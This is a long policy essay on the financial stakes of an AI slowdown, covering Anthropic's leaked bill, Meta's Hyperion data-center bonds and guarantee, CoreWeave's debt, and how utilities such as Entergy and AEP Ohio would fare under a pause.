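Private drafts can be a better guide than essays to what a company will accept. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

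The court requirement matters most for owners of capital. An official who can withhold approval may stop a model for months while its developer prepares a case, which costs the developer money. If the official must first convince a judge that catastrophe is imminent, the developer benefits from any delay, and evidence about an unreleased model may never meet that standard.

The federal override of state laws could also protect data centers, depending on which laws it covered. By the autumn of 2026, states had become the most likely source of restrictions. A federal law that replaced only state rules on AI models would not affect building permits, but a broadly worded one might give companies grounds to challenge a state's construction pause in court.

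The three main proposals in Congress by early December were all stricter. Each would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Amodei's November outline, published after the leak, came closer to these proposals because it included government power over risky training. Either Anthropic had changed its position under criticism, or its drafters had written something more cautious than its chief executive wanted. The final text Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence of its position than the leaked document or the outline.

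### Why ask for a limit

The possibility that Amodei is sincerely concerned deserves weight because he was working on AI's dangers in 2016, before Anthropic existed or had any capital to defend. The company's legal form also allows it to act on such concern. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its board. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it resembles a body for good governance more than one for safety.

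Concern is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own but will not slow down on its own. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a statement that pacing must apply across the industry. He also reads it as a plan to have AI speed up its own development, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo reports that the November amendment added that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Amodei thus wants to restrain the process his company's business plan depends on, but only if competitors face the same restraint.

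A company with fixed payments and customers who can leave would likely insist that any slowdown also bind its rivals. So would someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown, since a slowdown by one developer might only put a less careful one in front. Amodei makes both points when he writes that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". We therefore can't tell from this condition which motive is stronger.

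A rule that binds every company can also keep the leader ahead. Karpf (2026) makes this complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. He does not deny that the concern may be genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. If the proposal merely froze Anthropic's lead, though, the companies trailing Anthropic should have objected, yet Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Altman might have hoped to use the time to catch up, but he could have done that more easily by letting Anthropic slow down alone.

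Musk's support is hard to explain by xAI's contracts with Anthropic. Under the September draft, Anthropic could end most of its $84.5 billion of agreements with xAI on 90 days' notice. If a slower pace reduced Anthropic's need for chips, it would presumably drop these agreements before those that required it to pay whether or not it needed the chips. This risk may not have troubled Musk because he could rent the capacity to someone else while chips remained scarce.

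Continued income from inference explains how the developers could afford the slowdown they proposed, but not why they proposed it, since they could have kept that income by staying silent. Slower development may even have saved Anthropic a small amount. If it had freed enough research chips to replace half of the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, the company's third-quarter operating loss would have become a profit of about $1.9 billion. That assumes the freed chips could do the same work, and that customers wouldn't have spent less on models that improved more slowly.

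A wish for relief from the spending race that MacCarthy and Klaus describe is a weaker explanation for the calls to slow down. Anthropic kept signing contracts after Amodei's September essay. Between the draft that Reuters saw that month and November, its minimum payment to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and its minimum to Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. A further amendment on 10 November put its total compute commitments at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This doesn't rule the explanation out, because a company trapped in a race would also keep signing until a rule bound its rivals. But developers who mainly wanted relief would have asked for a cap on chips or data centers, and none of the proposals contains one.

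Sacks, who had left his earlier post but was advising President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. In the most familiar version, large firms seek rules that are too expensive for small competitors to meet. Risk assessments and resident evaluators would cost a start-up proportionally more than they would cost Anthropic, unless the law applied only to the most advanced models.

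The leaked bill fits a different version. Its lenient rules would have done little to keep anyone out, but they could have displaced stricter rules. Companies that expect regulation anyway can gain by proposing a mild draft early. Sacks's charge therefore has some force against the October bill, but less against a November outline that would let officials stop Anthropic's own training.

Concern about AI probably explains why these developers asked for limits, and their finances help to explain which limits they asked for. Amodei's refusal to support a general pause is consistent with his stated views about China and the benefits of AI, but also with $69.8 billion of payments due within a year. If a developer endorsed a long halt despite such payments, that would be much stronger evidence against the sunk-capital argument.

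Investors did not treat the requests as a threat. They bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares two months after Amodei's first essay, and the shares rose when trading began.

### The companies that own the data centers

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are better protected from a slowdown than Anthropic. They own the buildings, have large businesses outside AI, and would still collect Anthropic's minimum payments during a training pause. But those payments depend on Anthropic's ability to pay, and they cover only a small part of what the three companies have built. The minimum owed to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year, while Amazon's cloud business had $51.1 billion in capital spending in the third quarter alone.

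Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, their customer. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, with an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to Amazon's quarterly report, cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic warned in its draft that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are simultaneously investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, so their interests may diverge from Anthropic's. If a training pause weakened Anthropic, Amazon might lose money on its shares while still being owed payment under its contract. It would then have to decide whether to enforce that contract against a company it partly owned.

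Most of what these companies have said about slowing down has come from the heads of their AI laboratories. Axios reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's September call. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might run away from human control. Neither statement commits the parent company to leave chips idle. Suleyman's statement also covers only Microsoft's own models, so Microsoft could stop work on one of them and still rent the capacity to other developers.

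A law that followed Amodei's outline would apply to Google's Gemini models as well as Claude. Alphabet could then lose some of its advantage as a developer while still earning income from renting computing capacity to Anthropic, so Hassabis and the executives who sell that capacity may want different things from Congress. Anthropic has no such second business, so it would have to earn the $121.3 billion it is to pay Google from the models the law allowed it to sell.

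## Lenders to Meta's Hyperion data center

Meta has begun to rent computing capacity on a large scale, as Anthropic does, even at a site it is building itself. Outside investors own most of Hyperion, a campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and bondholders have paid for nearly all of it. Meta could still lose more from a pause than the investors and bondholders would, because it has promised to cover most of their potential losses.

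### Who paid for the buildings

Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80% of the joint venture behind Hyperion, and Meta would own 20%. The venture expects to spend about $27 billion on buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. That list doesn't include chips, which Meta will presumably supply itself.

Beignet Investor, a company created to finance Hyperion, sold $27.3 billion of bonds in October 2025. The bonds pay 6.58% interest, and Beignet will repay the principal gradually until 2049. The investment firm Pimco bought $18 billion of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report included in Miller's (2026) *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, filed with Louisiana's utility regulator. BlackRock, another investment firm, bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune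 (2025).

Blue Owl's funds put in much less. Meta's announcement mentions about $7 billion in cash, while the Journal says Blue Owl invested about $3 billion. The other $4 billion or so was probably borrowed, since Meta said bonds would supply part of Blue Owl's capital. The bonds alone roughly equal the cost of construction, so if nobody guaranteed them, almost any fall in the value of the campus could keep bondholders from being fully repaid.

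The rating agency S&P nevertheless rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself. Its analysts considered the project fairly risky on its own but thought Meta's backing reduced the risk, according to The Information. That backing includes rent. Meta (2026) told investors that its leases start in 2029, last four years and can be renewed for up to 20 years in total. It owes $12.31 billion for the first four years, or about $3.1 billion a year, compared with about $1.8 billion a year in interest on the full $27.3 billion.

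The leases are short because a longer commitment would have counted as a long-term liability in Meta's accounts. According to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning that it involved especially difficult judgements. Most of Hyperion is therefore missing from the buildings and debts on Meta's balance sheet, which understate Meta's stake in a pause. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Meta put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion, more than the bondholders lent.

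### The residual value guarantee

A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset will be worth at least a stated amount at a later date. Meta's guarantees for Hyperion total about $28 billion, an amount that falls over time. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference if the property is worth less than the guaranteed amount.

Suppose Meta leaves when the first leases expire in 2033. The guaranteed amount has fallen to $25 billion, and Beignet still owes bondholders $24 billion. Both figures are invented, though $24 billion is about what would remain if Beignet repaid the bonds in equal yearly instalments from 2029. The venture sells the campus at market value and pays the bondholders before the owners.

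| Sale price | Meta pays | Bondholders receive | Owners receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 billion | $0 | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 billion, and the guarantee does not apply | $0 | $5 billion | $0 |

As long as the guarantee applies, bondholders get all their money back, even if the campus is nearly worthless. If it doesn't apply, they lose $19 billion in this example. According to the Journal, the guarantee also covers Blue Owl's investment, plus a modest profit. A Blue Owl manager called the deal "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return". So Blue Owl, the majority owner of the campus, may have little reason to fight a pause if it can rely on Meta's guarantee.

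The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation. Meta makes its last renewal decision at the end of that period, and if it renews, a final four-year lease runs until the bonds mature. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a guide to the deal's documents, cites Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan as saying that the guaranteed amount stays above the outstanding debt throughout. S&P was slightly more cautious, judging the guarantee sufficient to repay the debt "in most plausible cases", in a passage quoted in testimony attached to Miller's motion.

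### A delay, a fall in chip prices or a ban

The full leases and the guarantee's conditions are not public. MTS reports that only qualified institutional investors who agree to confidentiality can read the offering document, so everyone else has to infer from summaries how the guarantee would work under a ban.

If a construction pause only delayed Hyperion's opening, bondholders would still be paid on time. Meta must pay full rent from June 2029 even if construction is late, and it gets the money back gradually as credits, according to *Study*, from the newsletter findvalue23. It must also cover construction costs above 105% of the budget. If a pause delayed the whole campus by two years, Meta would pay about $6.2 billion for buildings it couldn't yet use. Meta would therefore have a stronger reason than the bondholders to seek an exemption for unfinished sites. It is less clear who would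 pay if the law prevented Hyperion from ever opening.

A fall in chip prices would hurt Meta before its lenders, because the bonds paid for none of the chips. It could also signal weak demand for AI, which would reduce the value of the campus, but the guarantee is meant to cover that loss. Lenders in some other deals depend directly on chips. The Journal described a plan for a separate company to borrow up to $12.5 billion at 10.5% interest, buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. If xAI stopped paying during a halt, those lenders would have to recover their money from chips that had lost most of their buyers.

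A ban on using the campus is the hardest case. Under a training pause, Meta could still run inference there and would have little excuse for withholding rent. Under a full halt, whether Meta had to keep paying would depend largely on the lease. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) recommends letting tenants leave early only after a serious failure by the landlord or prolonged force majeure, if at all. Even then, it suggests charging the tenant a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt. Clifford Chance advised on Hyperion's financing, so Hyperion's leases may well follow these recommendations.

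The guarantee applies when Meta "decide[s]" to leave. If Meta didn't renew because a ban had made the campus useless, that would still be a decision, and the guarantee would probably apply. If the law itself ended the lease, Meta could argue that it hadn't decided to leave. In the example above, $19 billion of the bondholders' money would depend on whether that argument succeeded.

The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to keep renting an idle campus. Suppose a full halt is in force in 2033 and Hyperion has no market value. Leaving would cost Meta $25 billion. Renewing for four years at the same rent would cost about $12.3 billion, and leaving after that would cost perhaps $21 billion more if the halt was still in force. Ignoring interest, renewing would be cheaper if Meta saw more than a 40% chance that the halt would end by 2037 and restore the campus's value. Bondholders would keep receiving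 rent, and Meta would have a strong reason to lobby for an end to the halt because it had paid $12.3 billion expecting one.

### Large lenders and small savers

Pimco holds about two thirds of the Hyperion bonds and BlackRock more than a tenth. MTS quotes a Morgan Stanley banker who put the number of investors in the low double digits. A group that small could organise easily, as Olson's theory of collective action predicts, and Pimco has enough at stake to pay for a lobbying campaign alone.

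But Pimco mostly invests other people's money. It manages over $2 trillion for pension funds, insurers and individual savers, so even a total loss on Hyperion would cost its clients less than 1% of their investments on average. That is too little for them to organise. Pimco could organise them, but it would bear only a small part of the loss, mainly in fees and reputation. If it charged 0.4% a year, for example, $18 billion of bonds would bring it $72 million a year.

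Savers are exposed to many other AI borrowers. Researchers at the Japanese bank MUFG estimated that AI-related sectors made up 18% of the investment-grade corporate bond index at the end of 2025, according to GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down*. Rating agencies consider investment-grade bonds relatively safe. A fund that tracks the index has to hold AI debt whatever its manager thinks of AI.

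Banks' risks are more concentrated, especially during construction. Clifford Chance explains that a bank or private credit fund (an investment fund that makes loans) typically finances the building work, and the borrower repays that loan by selling a bond once the site is finished and earning rent. A construction pause would delay the bond sale and therefore the first lender's repayment.

One such loan, arranged in 2025, provides $38 billion for two data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle will lease for OpenAI's use. According to the Journal, more than 30 banks took part and were trying to sell the debt to insurers and investment funds. The loan lasts five years. If a pause delayed completion by two years, the banks might have to extend the loan or take over half-finished buildings. The average share is under $1.3 billion. A large bank could absorb a loss of that size, but it would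 noticeably hurt a regional bank.

Oracle's promise to pay is also worth less than Meta's. In April 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) gave a preliminary BBB rating to $14 billion of bonds for an Oracle-leased campus in Michigan. S&P has since cut Oracle's own rating to BBB-, one notch above junk, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026). If a pause pushed Oracle's rating down to junk, insurers would have to hold more capital against its debt, and some funds would have to sell it. Lenders to an Oracle site therefore have more reason than Hyperion's bondholders to worry about what a pause would do to their tenant.

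### CoreWeave's weaker promise

Hyperion's bonds rose about 10% after the sale, according to findvalue23. CoreWeave's lenders have had a much worse year. The company had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By mid-October it had around $50 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Analysts expected the company to lose $2.13 billion in 2026 on revenue of nearly $13 billion.

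CoreWeave sold bonds in June that yielded 9.675%. By mid-October their yield had risen to about 15%, compared with an average of 8.41% for risky corporate borrowers (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026)). If the bonds had six years left, that rise would have cut their price by about a fifth. The yield on another CoreWeave bond passed 16%. Insuring $10 million of the company's debt against default cost about $1 million a year, which BNN Bloomberg equated to a nearly 63% chance of default within five years. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking on risk.

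Lenders were worried about overbuilding weeks before the elections made construction pauses more likely. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes CoreWeave as an early warning sign for AI investment in general.

Lenders' losses in a halt would also depend on the type of loan. In 2024 a group led by the investment firm Blackstone agreed to lend CoreWeave $7.5 billion, secured by its chips and customer contracts. In an ordinary default, the lenders could take over the chips and collect what customers owed. A full halt would reduce the value of both the chips and the contracts, because the chips couldn't lawfully run and customers might be excused from paying. Unsecured lenders would be paid from whatever remained.

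A construction pause would affect the two groups differently. For lenders secured on working chips, the collateral would hold its value or even gain. CoreWeave's other bondholders depend more on the whole company's earnings, including those from sites it hasn't opened. But neither group would gain much from higher rents, since a lender can receive no more than the agreed interest and principal. So creditors have less reason than owners to lobby for a pause, even where it makes their loans safer.

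### How creditors would fight a halt

Creditors seldom lobby on technology policy because contracts protect them, they lend to many industries, and they can often sell their loans. A $500 million portfolio of data center loans came up for sale after the November elections, and a lender who sells at a small discount no longer needs to persuade Congress. But each sale passes the loans to a new owner, and in a full halt sellers would find few buyers. The remaining holders would then have a reason to organise.

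Creditors have lobbied hard when a government threatened their claims directly. Hedge funds that refused Argentina's offers after its 2001 default backed a lobbying group in Washington for years. Holders of Puerto Rico's debt lobbied Congress in 2016 over a law that let the island reduce what it owed. In both cases a few investors held large claims, and the dispute was about repayment, a subject they understood. Holders of data center debt would probably lobby in the same way, over compensation and the wording of exemptions, and leave others to argue about whether AI is dangerous.

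The lenders would also sue, most likely starting with Meta, the tenant, because bondholders have a much stronger claim to its guarantee than to compensation from the government. American courts have been reluctant to award compensation for temporary bans. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. In *Omnia* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and the Court denied compensation to a customer who had contracted to buy some of it. Bondholders who lost rent because of a government order to a data center might be in a similar position.

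A pause ordered by Louisiana might be easier to challenge. The state's constitution, as reproduced in CapEdge's *Louisiana Takings Clause*, requires compensation for property "taken or damaged" by the state, a broader phrase than the federal one. But it also allows reasonable use of the state's power to protect the public, which officials would cite to defend a pause as a safety measure. Even a weak lawsuit could help creditors if it led a legislature to exempt projects that had already borrowed money.

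Lenders can put pressure on borrowers more quickly than on governments, by charging more or refusing to lend. They charged Meta more for a similar $12 billion project in El Paso, Texas, in 2026, according to the trade publication Capacity. If a pause became likely, they could demand leases that require the tenant to pay even if the law changes. That would shift still more of the risk, and the reason to lobby, to companies such as Meta. If lenders stopped financing new sites, construction would slow, which is what supporters of a construction pause want.

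Creditors could also warn that a halt would cause a financial crisis. They could point to the Bank of England's warning in December 2025 that losses on lending for AI infrastructure could add to the damage from a fall in AI share prices. The Bank cited industry estimates that this infrastructure could cost over $5 trillion in five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Two months earlier, the International Monetary Fund had estimated that American and European banks had about $4.5 trillion of exposure to investment funds and other non-bank lenders. Banks could therefore lose money on data centers they did not finance directly.

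Neither institution was assessing a government halt, and the warning would be more convincing for some measures than for others. Hyperion's bonds are too small, and Meta is too rich, for a problem there to endanger the financial system. Most rents would still be paid during a training pause. A full halt could cause CoreWeave, several developers and perhaps Oracle to miss payments at about the same time, and banks would then have a serious case that the financial system was at risk. Governments respond quickly to such cases. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, investors and company founders pleaded publicly for its depositors, and regulators guaranteed all the bank's deposits within two days.

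Yet a government can rescue lenders without lifting the ban that hurt them. In March 2020, while public-health orders were closing businesses across the United States, the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds. Bond prices recovered while the orders stayed in place, and the Fed bought only about $14 billion of bonds. A similar promise during an AI halt would satisfy many creditors, but Meta would still owe rent on an idle campus.

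## Utilities building for data centers in Louisiana and Ohio

If Hyperion fails, its bondholders can turn to Meta's guarantee. Entergy Louisiana, the utility building gas plants to power the campus, may also be able to limit its losses, because state regulators can let it charge its other customers for unneeded plants. A utility that expects regulators to do this has much less to fear from a pause.

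### How a utility makes a profit

Most American utilities have a legal monopoly on delivering electricity in their territory, and a state commission sets their prices. Customers repay operating costs, such as fuel and wages, with no mark-up. They also repay the price of each plant gradually over its expected life, through a depreciation charge. The utility's profit comes from a return that the commission allows on the part of its investment that customers haven't yet repaid.

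Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a gas plant that should last 30 years. Shareholders provide half the money, lenders provide the rest at 5% interest, and the commission allows shareholders a 10% return. In the first year, customers pay $100 million for depreciation, $75 million for interest and $150 million for profit, plus fuel and other running costs. The annual profit shrinks as customers repay the cost of the plant, falling to $75 million in the 16th year. Over 30 years, it adds up to about $2.3 billion.

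A utility therefore increases its profit mainly by building more. Economists call the resulting incentive to overbuild the Averch–Johnson effect, after a 1962 paper. It arises when the allowed return is higher than investors need. If they could earn 8% elsewhere at similar risk, a ban on the $3 billion plant would cost them only the extra two percentage points on their $1.5 billion, or $30 million in the first year.

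A halt after the plant was built could cost them much more. If the halt came after 15 years and the commission removed the plant's cost from customers' bills, the utility would lose the $1.5 billion it hadn't yet recovered and still have to repay its lenders. If the commission instead let the utility keep charging for the plant, shareholders would lose only future growth, and customers would pay for a plant they might not need.

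### Entergy's plants for Meta

Louisiana's regulators voted four to one in August 2025 to approve Entergy's first three plants for Meta, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). The plants total 2,262 megawatts and are expected to cost $3.2 billion. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, put the cost of a new transmission line at $550 million. Walmart and the Sierra Club signed the settlement that the commission approved, but other environmental groups, consumer groups and industrial customers objected (S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025)).

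The electricity contract runs for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions. While it lasts, its minimum monthly charges are meant to cover the plants' yearly cost, including Entergy's return. But the plants have an accounting life of 30 years, so after 15 years of operation half of the $3.2 billion would still be unpaid.

More than half may still be unpaid when the contract expires. Larry Hand, Entergy Louisiana's vice president for regulatory and public affairs, told the commission that the contract would expire in 2041 and that the plants would take three to four years to build (Louisiana Public Service Commission transcript, 2025). If the plants open in 2029, they will have run for 12 years by 2041, leaving about $1.9 billion unpaid.

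In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay for seven more gas plants that Entergy wants to build (Blum, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*, 2026). A month later Entergy raised its four-year capital spending plan by nearly a third, to $57 billion, mainly because of Meta (Bloomberg, *Meta's Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion*, 2026). The new investment that includes the seven plants totals $12.9 billion, according to S&P Global.

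If shareholders provide half of that and earn 9.7%, close to the return that Hand said the commission allows, they would make about $630 million in the first full year. On the same assumptions, the three approved plants would bring in $155 million. These figures may be too high, since Hand said Entergy had earned less than its allowed return in all but two of the past eight or so years, often because of storms. A construction pause that stopped the expansion would still eliminate about four times as much profit as Entergy can expect from the approved plants. Shareholders could invest their money elsewhere, though, so if the allowed return is two percentage points more than they need, the expansion is worth about $130 million a year to them.

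The commission is due to vote on the seven plants on 16 December 2026. Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, reports that local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, saying that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure, the lightning directive, without telling the public. The directive exempts utilities from testing the market before they build, according to the television station WBRZ.

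### Who would owe the rest

Hand argued that nobody would be stuck with the first three plants in 2041. If Meta left, he said, Entergy would have "half paid for generators" to replace its ageing ones. By then, about 27,000 megawatts of the gas and steam plants now running in the region would be roughly 30 years old or more. Meta's ten plants total less than 30% of that capacity, so the argument is fairly convincing for 2041, although the region covers parts of four states and several utilities.

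It is weaker for a pause that begins in the early 2030s. Many of the older power plants would still have years of use left, and a full halt would empty other data centers at the same time, leaving the region with spare power. Entergy would then depend on Meta's promises.

Those promises have become harder to assess since the vote. Entergy's contract is with Laidley, a company that Meta owned when the commission approved the plants. Laidley now belongs to Beignet, the company that issued Hyperion's bonds. Miller, a lawyer for two groups that opposed the plants, argued in January 2026 that customers have no enforceable guarantee now that Meta no longer owns Laidley. That probably goes too far, because a company that signs a guarantee for a subsidiary ordinarily remains bound after selling it, unless the guarantee says otherwise.

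Her other objections are stronger. The guarantee has a cap, so Meta might not cover the full loss. Miller's expert witness, Catherine Kunkel, also found it unclear whether Laidley would have to pay Entergy's termination fees before it repaid investors. If Meta stopped renting Hyperion in 2033, after the plants had run for four years, about $2.8 billion of their cost would be outstanding. Bondholders and Entergy's customers might then compete for the same money.

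Entergy's shareholders or its other customers would have to pay whatever Laidley and Meta didn't, and the commission would choose between them. Regulators normally ask whether the utility acted prudently, meaning that its decisions were reasonable given what it knew or should have known at the time. A utility that built in good faith before an unexpected halt would usually pass that test. Miller cites a South Carolina case in which regulators stopped a utility from recovering $1.962 billion it had spent on an abandoned nuclear project, but they did so because the company had withheld information from them.

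The prudence test also covers decisions to continue building. If Entergy kept building after a halt had become likely, the commission could refuse to make customers pay for the later work. The November elections have made it harder for any utility to claim that it couldn't foresee limits on data centers, although they gave less warning of a full halt.

Legislatures can also change the test. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court let Pennsylvania stop utilities from charging customers for cancelled nuclear plants, even though the utilities had spent the money prudently. But when states opened electricity markets to competition in the 1990s and some old plants could no longer earn back their cost, California, Pennsylvania and Texas let utilities collect much of the shortfall through a charge on customers' bills. After an AI halt, utilities would probably ask state legislatures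 for a similar charge.

### Households as a group with a stake

Entergy Louisiana has roughly 1.1 million customers. If it divided $1.6 billion equally among them over 15 years, each would pay about $8 a month, plus a return on the unpaid balance. In practice, large factories would pay more than households, and electricity from the plants would offset some of the cost. Hand had told the commission that the deal would change a typical bill by about a dollar a month, up or down, but he assumed Meta would pay its share.

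An extra $8 a month is enough to annoy households but too little to make one hire a lobbyist, so Olson's theory predicts that they will stay unorganised. Industrial customers are fewer and have much larger bills, which may be why some opposed Entergy's plan themselves. Ohio partly makes up for households' lack of organisation with a state office, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, that represents them before regulators.

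Before a utility builds a plant for a data center, a construction pause protects households because it keeps the utility from spending money they might have to repay. Once the plant is built, households need the data center to keep paying its share of the cost, so a full halt could raise their bills. Customers who fought Entergy's plants in 2025 could therefore have a financial reason to oppose a halt in 2032.

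They may also know less than Entergy and Meta about how likely that is. In August 2026 the commission rejected a judge's recommendation that would have let opponents subpoena information about Hyperion's jobs and power demand (McEwen (2026), in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*).

### AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not generate it, so if a data center failed to open, the company would have idle lines and substations but no idle power plants. By the summer of 2025, it had received requests from 50 data center customers for connections totalling 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. By then, AEP Ohio had paused new data center agreements in central Ohio while regulators considered new rules, the public radio station WYSU (2025) reported.

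The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, or PUCO (2025), ordered the new rules on 9 July 2025 as a tariff, a utility's published schedule of prices and terms. A large new data center must pay for up to 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. A customer may take up to four years to reach its full demand and must then stay for at least eight more. It must also prove that it can pay, and it owes a fee if it cancels. Companies with weak credit must post more collateral.

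Suppose that serving one data center costs AEP Ohio $40 million a year, and that the data center would cover this cost if it paid for all its contracted capacity. If it stood idle, it would owe $26 million under the old minimum, leaving $14 million for others to pay. Under the new minimum, it would owe $34 million, leaving $6 million. The new tariff shifts more than half of that $14 million back to the data center.

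As in Louisiana, the protection ends long before the equipment wears out. If a power line lasts 40 years, 70% of its cost is still unpaid after 12 years. But a line near a growing city such as Columbus is more likely to be useful to other customers than a group of gas plants would be if demand fell across a whole region.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement behind the tariff, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). Technology and manufacturing interests proposed an alternative with lower minimum payments and easier exit terms. It would also have grouped data centers with other heavy users of electricity, News From The States reported. The Consumers' Counsel said the alternative would have shifted more of the cost to households. PUCO chose the settlement with AEP Ohio.

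PUCO treats data centers separately because it found that they bring industry-wide risks that other customers don't, in a passage quoted by the research institute EPRI. A full halt to AI would be one such risk, since it would idle every large AI data center on a utility's network on the same day, while the closure of a steel mill removes only one customer.

After the tariff took effect, requests for connections fell from 30 gigawatts to 5.6. AEP Ohio attributes the drop largely to speculative developers who left once they had to commit money. Some serious projects may also have moved to states with easier terms, so speculation may not explain the whole drop. The utility had asked for the tariff itself, presumably because it preferred fewer customers who would pay to more customers who might leave it with unused lines.

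In April 2026, PUCO tightened the terms by letting AEP Ohio set a minimum monthly charge for new data centers on top of the tariff (WYSU, *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes*, 2026).

### What utilities have lobbied for

Tariffs of this kind have spread quickly, with at least one in 20 states by late June 2026 and proposals under consideration in nine more, according to the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. The institute welcomed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promise to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need (Edison Electric Institute's *America's Electric Companies Partner to Protect Local Families & Small Businesses* (2026)). The pledge isn't binding. In July the institute's president, Drew Maloney, said that connecting data centers responsibly "creates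 win-wins in our communities" (The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026)).

Utilities have good reason to favour both growth, which earns them a return, and minimum payments, which reduce the chance that angry customers or regulators will later refuse to cover the cost. But the profit motive can also make utilities slow to question an optimistic forecast, particularly if other customers carry the risk. In *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, Martucci (2026) lists the utility profit model among the obstacles to screening out speculative projects.

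More than 200 companies and groups lobbied the federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier, and utilities were among the most active. *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026) reports that Pacific Gas and Electric spent $3.5 million on lobbying that quarter and Southern Company spent $3.2 million, though those sums cover every issue the companies lobbied on. One subject of the data center lobbying was a national ban on new data centers. Federal disclosure forms list the subject of lobbying but not the lobbyist's position, so they can't show how many utilities opposed the ban.

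The Edison Electric Institute, Meta and Google all reported lobbying on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centers pay for new generation. The House passed it in September. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). A utility could support such a bill and would lose little by it, since it would earn its return regardless of which customers paid for the generation.

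Utilities have also resisted measures that would help data centers grow but weaken the utilities' own position. Utilities and many states opposed much of a federal plan to speed up connections by expanding Washington's authority over utilities, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *As Seen in State of the Union*. In Louisiana, Hand argued against letting Meta generate its own power, saying Meta would need twice as many generators to be equally reliable. Entergy would have earned no return on generators that Meta owned.

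The closest contact between a utility and its regulators came to light in August 2026. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Hand twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions, in support of Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. Spending totals don't capture this kind of influence or Huang's meetings with Trump. Hand's access also gives Entergy a way to affect how the commission would divide the losses from a pause.

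### How utilities would respond to a pause

| Measure | What a utility would lose | What it would probably do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training pause | Little at first, because chips running inference still use power | Stay out of the debate |
| Construction pause | Returns on plants and lines it hasn't yet built | Oppose it, or seek exemptions for projects that regulators have approved |
| Limit on chip sales or production | Some future growth | Hold customers with empty buildings to their minimum payments |
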